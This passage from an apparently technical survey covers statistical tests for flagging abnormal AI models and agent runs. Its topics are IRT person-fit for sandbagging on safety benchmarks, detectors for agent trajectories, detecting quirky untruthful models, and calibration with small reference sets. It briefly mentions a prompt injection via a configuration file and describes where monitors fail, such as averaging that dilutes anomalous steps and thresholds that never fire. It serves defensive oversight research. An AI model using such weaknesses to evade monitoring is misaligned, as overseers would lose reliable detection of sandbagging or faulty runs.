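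In the four-item example, the subtracted term is zero because the easy and hard items balance each other at ability 0. For a model with ability 2, most of the items are easy, and the variance falls from 0.89 to 0.57. In a long test with the same mix of items, that model's uncorrected l_z would have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. A tester using the usual 5% threshold of −1.64 would flag only about 2% of such models.

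Sinharay found that textbooks and software had introduced an error into the correction by adding an unnecessary adjustment to the mean. In simulations with 12 items and an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 1.6% with the adjustment and 1.2% without it. With 72 items, the rates were 1.3% and 1.1%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took their threshold from the scores of real models instead of assuming a normal distribution. The 10th percentile of those scores was −0.87, closer to zero than the −1.28 of a standard normal distribution, as expected from the reduced variance. An empirical threshold can also compensate for flaws in the 2PL. On HarmBench, a curve with a minimum pass rate fitted slightly better by one common criterion, perhaps because the automated judge was lenient on some items. Ordinary models would then pass hard items more often than the 2PL predicts, but this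 would affect the 171 models as well as the suspect.

However, a single threshold gives a 10% false-alarm rate only on average over the cohort, and the rate may differ between strong and weak models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) calculated a similar person-fit statistic for language models on medical questions and found that models with low ability in a topic had a wider spread of scores, with more scores far below zero. If the same is true of safety benchmarks, a single threshold would too often flag permissive models that aren't hiding anything. The tester could compare the suspect only with models of similar ability, as with the bank deployments.

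### Fitting many items to few models

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks have thousands of items and perhaps a couple of hundred models. If every model above some ability happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prevent this by regularising the fit with a prior, an initial assumption about which values are plausible, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary ones. To check that this worked, they randomly split the models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without regularisation, the items retained 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another collection of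 harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Regularisation raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

An inflated discrimination estimate distorts l_z by making unexpected answers look far too improbable. Suppose a model fails an item whose difficulty is two units below its ability. If the discrimination is 1, this failure lowers l by 2.1, but if the estimate is wrongly 3, it lowers l by 6.0. A few such items could make a normal model look anomalous.

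Regularisation doesn't remove every problem with small cohorts. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models, using answers simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. The simulations didn't test person-fit, but l_z depends on the same item estimates.

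#### In-sample scores

The study used the same cohort to estimate the items' difficulty and discrimination and to set the threshold of −0.87. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested shortened versions of the benchmarks, they held out a quarter of the models from the fitting, but they describe no such split for person-fit. The 171 reference scores are therefore in-sample, which makes new models look more anomalous than they are.

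A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. For an unregularised fit with two parameters per item and N models, the numerator of l_z is lower for a new normal model by about 2/N per item on average, or 2.3 in total with 196 items and 171 models. The denominator can't exceed 9.3 for 196 items, so the new model's l_z is lower by at least 0.25. If the cohort's scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, this raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 18%. Regularisation makes the parameters adapt less to the cohort, so the true increase is probably smaller.

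### Related models

The 10% figure also depends on whether a normal suspect is exchangeable with the reference models. The 192 models came from 36 developers, but 36 of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, 19 came from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI. The list included GPT-4o mini under both its general name and a dated one. Models from different developers can also be related. Nous Research and NVIDIA, for example, contributed models built on Meta's Llama.

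Related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guesses. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. On a separate leaderboard, two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

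Grouping models by developer doesn't capture all of this dependence. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

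*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found less evidence of a family effect. Across 15 small models estimating quantities, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. With only 15 models, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate family effect.

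Neither study shows directly how far IRT's assumptions fail. Models share some errors because certain questions are hard for all models, and the difficulty parameter already accounts for this. Similarity between models is a problem for l_z when it remains after accounting for ability and difficulty, as it would if all Qwen models tended to comply with one type of harmful request.

If l_z scores are correlated among models from the same developer, the 192 models provide less evidence for the threshold than 192 independent models would. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, their average score would be about as precise as that of 81 independent models, and with a correlation of 0.3, about as precise as that of 38.

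The result also depends on whether the cohort includes the suspect's relatives. A new Qwen model will probably look normal, because 36 similar models helped to determine what counts as normal, and the test may therefore miss a fault that the whole family shares. A healthy model from a new developer has no relatives in the cohort, so it may look strange just because it was trained differently. To control the false-alarm rate for such models, the tester would have to treat the developer as the unit, as in the hierarchical methods for deployments. With 36 developers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/37, or 2.7%, so the tester could use a 10% significance level but not a 1% level.

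Models built for different purposes can also have different normal patterns. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which rate other models' answers during training. Relative to their own average ability, these models were better at judging which answers people prefer and worse at factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units. A reward model would therefore look slightly unusual in a cohort of chat models even if it worked as intended.

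Testers who have the weights can investigate ancestry directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether the models were trained independently. The test reliably separated related from unrelated pairs among 21 models from six families, all with the same Llama architecture. It also confirmed that Mistral's Miqu-70B was not independent of Llama 2-70B. This approach doesn't work for models available only through an API.

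A tester can also create reference models whose ancestry is known. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) fine-tuned 100 versions of one small Qwen model, 50 of them with data about politics and government. They placed the versions on a map based on their answers, as in the TDKPS test, and trained a classifier to recognise which ones had seen the political data. Questions about politics separated the two groups much better than questions on unrelated topics. The method assumes that the labelled models and the new one are independent draws from the same population. That is reasonable for 100 versions of one base model produced by the same procedure, but the method gives no guarantee for a model with a different base. It also needs examples of models with the fault as well as normal ones.

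## How are single runs and single answers compared with normal ones?

A tester can collect hundreds of observations from a deployment, an endpoint or a model, and so can average out much of the chance variation. An operator checking whether something went wrong in one run of an agent has only the record of that run, so the result depends heavily on how the operator turns that record into data.

### Turning a run into data

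In a typical step of a run, the agent calls a tool with arguments, such as an order number, and receives a result. The operator can keep these steps as an ordered list or convert each one into an embedding or a set of activations.

Averaging the steps of each run allows runs of different lengths to be compared. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tested three standard detectors on such averages and found that averaging dilutes the anomalous steps. The best of the three caught only 57% of anomalous runs. An isolation forest caught 70%, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 78% of normal runs, which is worse than guessing.

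Averaging a feature over a run can hide a single anomalous step. Suppose one step in a 16-step run lies 4 standard deviations above the feature's usual value, and the other 15 steps are ordinary. The run's average rises by 4/16, or 0.25, of a single-step standard deviation. If steps are independent, the averages of normal 16-step runs have a standard deviation of 1/√16, which is also 0.25 in the same units. The run's average is therefore only one standard deviation above the mean for normal runs, and about one in six normal runs would have an average at least that high.

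Scoring each run by its strangest step, as Naagarajan and Streif did, keeps a single bad step visible. But a longer run is more likely to produce a high score by chance. If 1% of normal steps exceed a threshold and steps are independent, about 5% of normal five-step runs and 40% of normal 50-step runs will contain such a step. The operator should therefore set the threshold from the highest step score in each normal run, preferably using runs of similar length.

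### Profiles of permitted calls

*TraceAegis* uses normal runs to build a profile of the order in which an agent calls its tools and the values it passes between them. One of its test agents directs patients to clinics. The agent looks up a list of accepted symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can call them in either order.

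The method infers from normal runs which tools come first and which are interchangeable. It then splits this patient's run into two shorter sequences, each containing the two initial lookups and one department. A language model summarises many such sequences into rules, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

A new run has to pass two checks. The first flags any run containing a sequence that never occurred in the normal runs, such as one that calls orthopaedics before looking up the symptoms. If the sequence is familiar, the second check uses a language model to compare the run's details with the rules. This check should flag, for example, a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

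The researchers collected 1,300 normal runs and constructed 300 abnormal ones for the clinic agent, and did the same for an agent that handles purchasing requests. Half the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the rest had a familiar sequence with wrong details. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the method caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The published precision and accuracy imply it also flagged about 10 of 300 normal clinic runs (3%) and 21 of 300 normal purchasing runs (7%).

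These rates depend on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3 27B, the method caught 93.3% of the abnormal clinic runs but flagged about 36% of the normal ones. It caught all 150 unfamiliar purchasing sequences with either model. It caught 130 of the 150 purchasing sequences with wrong details when using DeepSeek, but only 64 when using Gemma. The method gives a yes-or-no verdict, so an operator can't reduce false alarms by raising a threshold.

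When runs were not split into short sequences, the language model combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single confused rule, and false alarms with DeepSeek rose to about 49%.

The abnormal runs also differed from normal ones in length. Normal clinic runs averaged 4.7 calls, runs with unfamiliar sequences 3.4, and runs with wrong details 6.6, so counting calls alone might have caught many of the abnormal ones. Naagarajan and Streif included a step count in their comparison for this reason, but *TraceAegis* compares its method only with language models.

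A technology company also tried the method on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's own security testers planted 140 anomalies in the order of the agent's calls or in the code it ran, and the method caught 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. These anomalies were also constructed, and there is no false-alarm rate for this trial.

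### Reconstructing normal runs

Advani's own detector uses a neural network called an autoencoder instead of explicit rules. The network reads the embeddings of a run's steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the original sequence from them. It is trained only on normal runs, so it should reconstruct them more accurately than strange ones, and the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

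But a sequence can be well formed and still be wrong for the task. For example, an agent asked to book a flight might carry out a normal hotel booking. Advani therefore trained a second part of the network to place each task close to its own run and far from the runs of other tasks. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught), was 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.92 with both parts.

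The training set had 5,752 normal runs. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into other normal runs. For instance, in a run about roaming charges and a phone upgrade, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to download. The detector caught 91% of the altered runs. Its precision was 94%, so it must have flagged about 5% of the 1,000 normal test runs.

That 5% comes from the threshold that gave Advani the best F1 score on a validation set, not from a calibration set of normal runs. The same GPT-5 procedure produced the anomalies in the validation and test sets, so the threshold might be less suitable for other anomalies. Inserting steps also makes a run longer, and the network reconstructs long runs less accurately even when they are valid. Part of the detector's success may therefore come from differences in length.

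Advani also tested the detector on runs from other sources. It caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of failures by groups of cooperating agents. Advani takes this as evidence that the detector generalises to real failures. Neither source contained normal runs, though, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The network may flag runs from unfamiliar systems whether or not they failed. To rule this out, a tester would need successful runs from the same systems.

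### Finding the faulty step in a failed run

Sometimes the operator knows that a run failed and wants to find out where it went wrong. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, built a detector for this purpose from 103 successful runs in which an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B carried out tasks with a variety of tools.

They represented each step by the model's average activations over the words in it, reduced to 64 numbers. Each run then becomes a series of points, which they treat as samples from a continuous curve. A neural network learns how the curve moves in successful runs and uses this to reconstruct each step of a failed run. The step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual point and the reconstructed one:

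eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

The researchers trained the network on 80% of the successful runs and used the other 20%, about 21 runs, to set a conformal threshold. The detector flags any step that scores above the 80th percentile of the steps in those runs, so the intended false-alarm rate is 20% per step.

The actual rate may not be 20%. The researchers also used the 21 runs to decide when to stop training, so the score isn't independent of the calibration set. Steps from the same run also aren't independent of each other. The rate applies to steps in successful runs, but the detector examines failed ones, where even a sensible step may look unusual if it follows a mistake.

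This threshold would be useless for telling failed runs from successful ones. Successful runs averaged about seven steps. If each step has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, 79% of successful seven-step runs would contain at least one flag.

Yeh and colleagues tested the detector on 88 real failed runs and labelled by hand the steps that contributed to each failure. The detector's average precision was 44%, its average recall was 48% and its F1 score was 0.435. GPT-5's F1 score was only 0.181 when it was asked to find the faulty steps by reading the record. But an isolation forest that scored each step separately reached 0.411, so modelling how steps follow one another added little to the F1 score.

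The AUROC averaged 0.629 across runs, compared with 0.589 for the isolation forest. A faulty step therefore outscored a harmless step from the same run only about 63% of the time. Yeh and colleagues point out that an unusual step may not have caused the failure, and that the step that did may look normal.

### Training on constructed failures

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and trained a model to recognise faults. Examples with labelled faults are scarce, so they made their own from expert demonstrations. At a chosen step, they introduced a fault, such as using a wrong argument, looping needlessly or ignoring a signal that the task was already finished. A language model then wrote the rest of the run. They paired the resulting 31,742 faulty runs with the originals, for a total of 63,484.

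They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 90% of the runs and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning raised recall from 69.0% to 82.5% and precision from 79.1% to 82.9%. It improved fault location much more. The share of cases in which the model identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error rose from 5.5% to 53.8%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model without data from one domain, in which agents act in physical or simulated surroundings. Its F1 score on that domain was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% for a model trained on all domains, although it located faults less accurately. The same procedure had created the faults in every domain, so the experiment shows that the model can handle new kinds of task but does not show how it would handle new kinds of failure.

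Constructed faults have one advantage over a reference set of successful runs. Liu and colleagues count a needless loop as a fault even if the agent completes the task, whereas a model of successful runs would treat such loops as normal. Successful runs can also contain more serious problems. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 265 successful runs by customer-service agents for a simulated shop and found that 21 broke at least one of five rules, such as where to send refunds.

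### Testing on real failures

Huang and colleagues also directly test detectors that learn only from successes. They collected runs from four benchmarks covering websites (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), specialised skills (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). Each benchmark has its own check of whether the agent succeeded, so the failures are real.

Three of the detectors come from the older field of computer log analysis. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to learn the usual combinations of tool calls and status codes, then measures how poorly a new run fits them. DeepLog predicts the next event from the previous ones, while LogBERT predicts events that the tester has hidden. In both, events to which the model assigns a low probability raise the run's anomaly score.

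The researchers treated each run as the subject and gave it the highest score it reached at any point. They then used successful calibration runs to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. The table gives the percentage of failed runs that each detector caught before the final step, followed by the percentage of successful runs it flagged.

| Detector | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
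|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 40.5 / 11.1 | 100 / 8.7 | 100 / 9.9 | 100 / 6.9 |
| DeepLog | 18.3 / 7.4 | 55.9 / 12.0 | 28.0 / 10.3 | 20.7 / 8.0 |
| LogBERT | 8.2 / 6.4 | 10.5 / 9.7 | 15.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 9.7 |
| PrefixGuard | 51.4 / 7.4 | 99.7 / 12.3 | 74.1 / 9.0 | 96.4 / 9.5 |

Calibration worked well, keeping all the false-alarm rates between 6% and 13% even though the detectors differ greatly in quality. LogBERT flagged failed runs hardly more often than successful ones, while the much simpler PCA detector caught every failed run on three benchmarks.

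However, its alarms came late, on average with only 4% to 8% of the run remaining on those three benchmarks. Such alarms are good enough for sorting runs afterwards but give an operator little time to intervene. Perfect detection so close to the end also suggests that the last few steps of failed runs have a distinctive feature that other systems' records may lack.

PrefixGuard, in the last row, learns from both successful and failed runs. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. The table uses a horizon of three steps, and longer horizons give earlier warnings. With a horizon of 37 steps on TerminalBench, alarms came with an average of 48% of the run remaining, counting missed failures as zero. At that horizon, the monitor caught 80.8% of failures and flagged 11.1% of successes. Huang and colleagues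 caution that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

### Thresholds that never raise an alarm

A detector can rank runs well and still never raise an alarm. Huang and colleagues found this when they tried to replace PrefixGuard's neural network with finite automata, which are easier to inspect. A finite automaton is always in one of a limited number of states, each with a fixed risk score. Each step of a run moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one.

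One experiment used 48 automata trained directly on the runs, one for each combination of four benchmarks, four limits on the number of states (8, 16, 32 and 64) and three random starting points. The thresholds were again set for a 10% false-alarm rate. Twenty-five of the 48 raised no alarm on any test run, including all 12 trained on WebArena.

The cause was tied scores. A run's score is the risk of the most dangerous state it reaches, so runs that reach the same state get the same score. Of the 136 successful runs in the WebArena calibration set, at most 12 may score at or above the threshold, because (1 + 12)/137 is 9.5%, but (1 + 13)/137 is 10.2%.

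In a closely related group of WebArena automata, between 15 and 62 of the 136 successful runs reached the state with the highest risk. Raising an alarm for that state would flag more than 10% of successful runs, which is over the limit. The threshold therefore has to be above the highest score, so no run can trigger an alarm.

The false-alarm rate is then zero, which satisfies the guarantee, but the test also detects no anomalies. A measure of ranking wouldn't reveal the problem, because these related automata kept 90% to 97% of the neural network's score on a standard ranking measure. The network raised alarms as intended because its 136 calibration runs had at least 135 different scores.

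A rounding error initially hid the problem in several of the 48 automata. The software was supposed to place the threshold just above the tied scores, but its 32-bit numbers were too coarse to represent such a small difference. Runs with tied scores therefore counted as alarms, which made both the false-alarm rate and the recall too high.

One solution is to use a finer score. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of states on SkillsBench from about a dozen to 80 or more, the number of silent automata fell from 13 to 1. The randomised p-values that Deng and Fu studied would also help. If 31 of 136 calibration runs are tied for the highest score, a new run with that score gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.234 (32/137), so it has a 43% chance of a p-value of at most 0.1. The operator would catch some of the failures, but chance would decide which ones.

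### Distances between activations

A single answer may be just one word, which leaves little to compare. If the tester has access to the model, its activations provide much more information. The tester can use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far these activations lie from those for normal answers.

Take two activations that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, with a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer with activations x and y is

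D² = (x² − 2 · 0.8 · xy + y²) / (1 − 0.8²)

Here are two answers with equally extreme individual values:

| Activations | D² | D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| (2, −2) | 40 | 6.3 |

Both activations are high in the first answer, which fits the usual pattern. In the second, one is high and the other low, which almost never happens in the reference set. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 11% of normal answers are at least as unusual as the first, and about two in a billion are at least as unusual as the second. Naagarajan and Streif's formula ignores correlations, so it gives both answers a score of 2.

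Real models have thousands of activations per layer, so the tester must estimate millions of correlations, which is difficult with a small reference set.

### Quirky models

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to find answers that a model produced in an unusual way, even if the answers look normal. To test such a method, researchers need a model that they know has two ways of answering, such as those from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. One of these models might add two numbers correctly when the prompt contains Alice's name but get one digit wrong when it contains Bob's.

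With Alice's easy questions as the reference set, the AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Suppose three of Bob's hard questions score 2, 5 and 6, and three of Alice's score 1, 3 and 4. Pairing each of Bob's questions with each of Alice's gives nine pairs. Bob's question has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

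The 2023 study reported an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting untruthful answers in this way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, published in April 2025, tested a wide range of features and scoring rules and found that some detectors separated the two kinds of answer well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. A high AUROC on one quirky model is therefore weak evidence that the same detector will work on another. This is a serious limitation in practice because an operator with no examples of the failure can't check which detector suits the model.

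### Unfamiliar inputs and unusual mechanisms

A detector may achieve a high AUROC by reacting to the difficulty of questions rather than recognising a different mechanism, because hard questions can themselves produce unusual activations. Such a detector would seem to work if a tester compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's easy ones.

In an invented example, anomaly scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Scores on Alice's easy questions average 0, and scores on her hard questions average 1.5 because they are harder. One detector reacts only to difficulty, so Bob's hard questions also average 1.5. Another also reacts to Bob's different way of answering, which raises their average to 3.5.

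| Bob's hard questions compared with | AUROC if the detector reacts only to difficulty | AUROC if it also reacts to the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's easy questions | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Alice's hard questions | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Comparing hard questions with hard questions shows that the first detector is no better than guessing, but it doesn't solve the problem of setting a threshold. If the tester has only Alice's easy questions for calibration, a threshold that flags 5% of them will also flag 44% of her hard questions, even though the model answers all of those truthfully. The second detector would still raise far too many false alarms, despite its AUROC of 0.92.

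A detector might also react to the unfamiliar name "Bob" rather than to how the model produces its answer, because the reference set contains only Alice's name. One control is to run the same procedure on a model that answers truthfully for both people. If the detector still separates Bob's questions from Alice's, it is at least partly reacting to the name. Replacing "Alice" with other names that don't trigger errors would provide a similar check.

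The same doubt applies to activations from agent runs. When Yeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with activations from three other language models reading the records of Qwen's runs, the detector performed only slightly worse. Another model's activations can't directly show how Qwen chose its actions, so most of the useful information was probably in the text of the steps. An operator who can't access an agent's activations may therefore be able to use another model's instead, but the detector's success is little evidence of an unusual mechanism inside the agent.

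## How large and how clean must the reference set be?

Testers often have few reference subjects. Yeh and colleagues set their threshold with about 21 successful runs, the models in the sandbagging study came from only 36 developers, and the company in the invented example has 39 reference deployments. Some reference subjects may also be abnormal without anyone having noticed.

### The smallest possible p-value

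A suspect that outscores all n references gets a rank p-value of 1/(n + 1), and no suspect can get a smaller one. The limit is 0.05 with 19 references and 0.01 with 99. A tester with 18 references and an α of 5% will therefore never flag any suspect. An α of 0.1% requires 999 references, and correcting for several scores requires more.

Some reference-set sizes also leave part of α unused. With 38 references and α = 5%, the tester can flag a suspect only if it outscores all of them, so the false-alarm rate is 1/39, or 2.6%. With 39 references, the tester can also flag a suspect that ranks second, and the rate is 2/40, or 5%.

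Once the reference set is large enough for the test to flag a subject, its limited size reduces power moderately. Suppose normal subjects' scores follow a Gaussian distribution, and abnormal subjects' scores have the same spread but an average two standard deviations higher. With 19 references and α = 5%, the test catches 56% of abnormal subjects. A tester who knew the exact distribution of normal subjects' scores would catch 64%. If the difference is three standard deviations, the figures are 85% and 91%.

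The smallest p-value the test can give depends on how many references the tester ranks the suspect against. If the company uses 20 deployments to fit the model and the other 19 to calibrate it, the smallest p-value is 0.05. The between-subjects design uses all 39 for both purposes, so it can reach 0.025.

Hennhöfer and colleagues' Python package offers faster ways to reuse references. Cross-conformal calibration divides the references into, say, ten groups and scores each group with a model fitted to the other nine. A bootstrap version fits models to many random resamples and scores each reference with the models that didn't use it. Both give a finer scale of p-values than a single split, but their guarantees are weaker. They save time by skipping the step that makes the between-subjects design exact, refitting everything with the suspect in the pool. The package can also draw a smooth curve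 through the calibration scores and read arbitrarily small p-values from its tail. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this has no finite-sample guarantee, because a p-value of 0.0001 from 50 references depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

The conformal guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. That is enough for a tester who draws one calibration set and tests one suspect. But an operator who screens thousands of runs against the same calibration set gets that set's own false-alarm rate, which can be above or below the average, and testing more runs doesn't change it.

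With 19 references and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. More than 10% of normal subjects lie above it only if all 19 references happened to come from the lower 90% of the population, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. In general, as Bates and colleagues explain, the rate for a random calibration set with continuous scores follows a beta distribution, Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. That is Beta(1, 19) for 19 references and Beta(5, 95) for 99. For α = 5%:

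| References | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate | Calibration sets with a rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 39 | 3.4 points | 8.8% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | Almost none |

The average rate is 5% in every row. Smaller values of α need more references, because the relative spread of the rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). With 1,600 references and α = 1%, about 3% of calibration sets still give a rate above 1.5%.

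Bates and colleagues deal with this by replacing each p-value with a larger one, called a calibration-conditional p-value. If the tester flags every subject whose rank p-value is at most i/(n + 1), the false-alarm rate behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Bates and colleagues choose limits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ so that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, all n of these rates are below their limits at once. A suspect with a rank p-value of i/(n + 1) gets the new p-value bᵢ. For at least 90% of calibration sets, flagging every subject whose new p-value is at most α therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most α, whichever α the tester chooses. The tester can replace 90% with any other confidence level, 1 − δ. The method requires the references to be independent, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

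One formula for adjusting p-values sets the smallest possible value at b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n), where n is the number of references and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 1,000 references and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

The loss of power is much greater for small sets. With 99 references, the same formula gives a p-value of about 0.045 to a suspect that outscores them all and 0.058 to one that ranks second, so only the first is flagged at α = 5%. The average false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, and power in the earlier example of a three-standard-deviation difference falls from about 90% to 68%. With 39 references, the smallest p-value is about 0.11, so the company could not flag any suspect. A correction designed for a single value of α would be less strict, but it would still need 45 references to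 flag any at α = 5%, because 0.95⁴⁴ is slightly more than 10%.

Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of p-value on the public datasets described earlier, again with a target false discovery rate of 20%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, one calibration set in ten gave a false discovery rate above 26.6% with ordinary p-values and above 17.3% with corrected ones. The correction also reduced the share of anomalies found from 41.7% to 9.6%. That share fell less on credit card fraud, from 67.9% to 61.1%, and hardly at all on the Shuttle data, where the detector separates anomalies from normal cases very well. The correction therefore suits operators who have many references and reuse them often. In a single test against a few dozen deployments, it removes most of the test's power, and the problem it addresses hardly affects the tester.

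### Comparing one subject with a handful of others

With five references, the rank p-value can't be smaller than 1/6. A tester can get a smaller p-value by assuming that the scores of non-anomalous subjects are normally distributed, but the usual threshold is then wrong.

Suppose five reference deployments refuse 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% of requests, and the suspect refuses 16%. The references have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation, s, of 1.58 percentage points. A z-test puts the suspect 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.00007. That p-value is too small, because the test treats the mean and standard deviation as known when they are only estimates from five deployments.

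The correct test allows for two further sources of error. The first is the reference mean. If normal subjects have variance σ², the suspect's own value varies by σ² and the mean of n references by σ²/n, so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The second is s, which replaces the unknown σ and is often too small in a small sample. The ratio

t = (x − x̄) / (s · √(1 + 1/n))

where x is the suspect's value and x̄ the reference mean, follows a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has longer tails than the normal curve. In the example, t is 3.46 and the p-value is 0.013, which is still fairly strong evidence but nearly 200 times larger than the z-test's figure.

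A one-sided z-test that flags anything more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean should have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the actual rate.

| References | Actual false-alarm rate | Threshold that gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.92 |
| 20 | 6.2% | 1.77 |
| 39 | 5.6% | 1.71 |

*Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived From Small Samples* (Crawford and Howell, 1998) proposed this test for neuropsychology, where a clinician may want to compare one patient with a few healthy people. The test is more conservative than the usual one-sample t-test, which treats the patient's score as a constant, according to *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls*, a page on the statistics wiki of the CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge.

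It is easy to use the one-sample test by mistake, because most statistical software offers it. It divides the difference by s/√n, which makes its t-value √(n + 1) times as large as Crawford and Howell's. For the company's 39 deployments, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, Crawford and Howell's test gives t = 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.10, the same as the rank test. The one-sample test gives t = 8.3. That is overwhelming evidence that the average refusal rate of normal deployments isn't exactly 16%, but a normal deployment's rate can differ from the average.

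If the reference values are normally distributed, Crawford and Howell's test works surprisingly well with few references. In the earlier example with a difference of three standard deviations, it detects 73% of abnormal subjects with only five references. But five values are too few to check for normality, and refusal rates close to zero are usually skewed. With 19 or more references, the rank test avoids assuming normality with little loss of power, at least for α = 5%.

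### Many features, few subjects

A Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Ten features have 10 variances and 45 covariances, while a hundred features have 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. If there are at least as many features as references, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and the tester can't calculate the distance.

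Below that point, the distance can be computed but is usually too large for new subjects. In a small sample, the references will by chance hardly vary along some combinations of features. The distance formula divides by this variation, so an ordinary subject that differs slightly from them along such a combination gets a very high score.

For normally distributed features, there is an exact correction. If D² is the squared distance of a new normal subject from n references with d features, then

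D² · n(n − d) / [d(n − 1)(n + 1)]

follows an F-distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. With one feature, this is the square of Crawford and Howell's t. For 50 references and ten features, the 5% threshold for D² is about 26. The chi-square threshold is only 18.3, and 19% of normal subjects exceed it. Here are the actual false-alarm rates for other cases when the chi-square threshold should give 5%:

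| Features | 50 references | 200 references |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 55% | 12% |

Using the F-distribution corrects the false-alarm rate but does not recover the lost power. Suppose abnormal subjects vary as much as normal ones, but their average is four standard deviations higher on one feature and no different on nine unrelated ones. With 50 references, a test of the one feature catches 97% of abnormal subjects, while a test of all ten catches about 67%, because the nine irrelevant features add noise. A tester with a few dozen references should therefore use only a few features, chosen before looking at the suspect.

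Shrinkage is another way to reduce the error. The tester replaces the estimated covariance matrix S with a weighted average, (1 − λ)S + λT, where T is a simpler matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. T often contains the estimated variances but no correlations. If all those variances are positive, any λ above zero makes the weighted average invertible, even when there are more features than references. The priors in regularised item response models work similarly.

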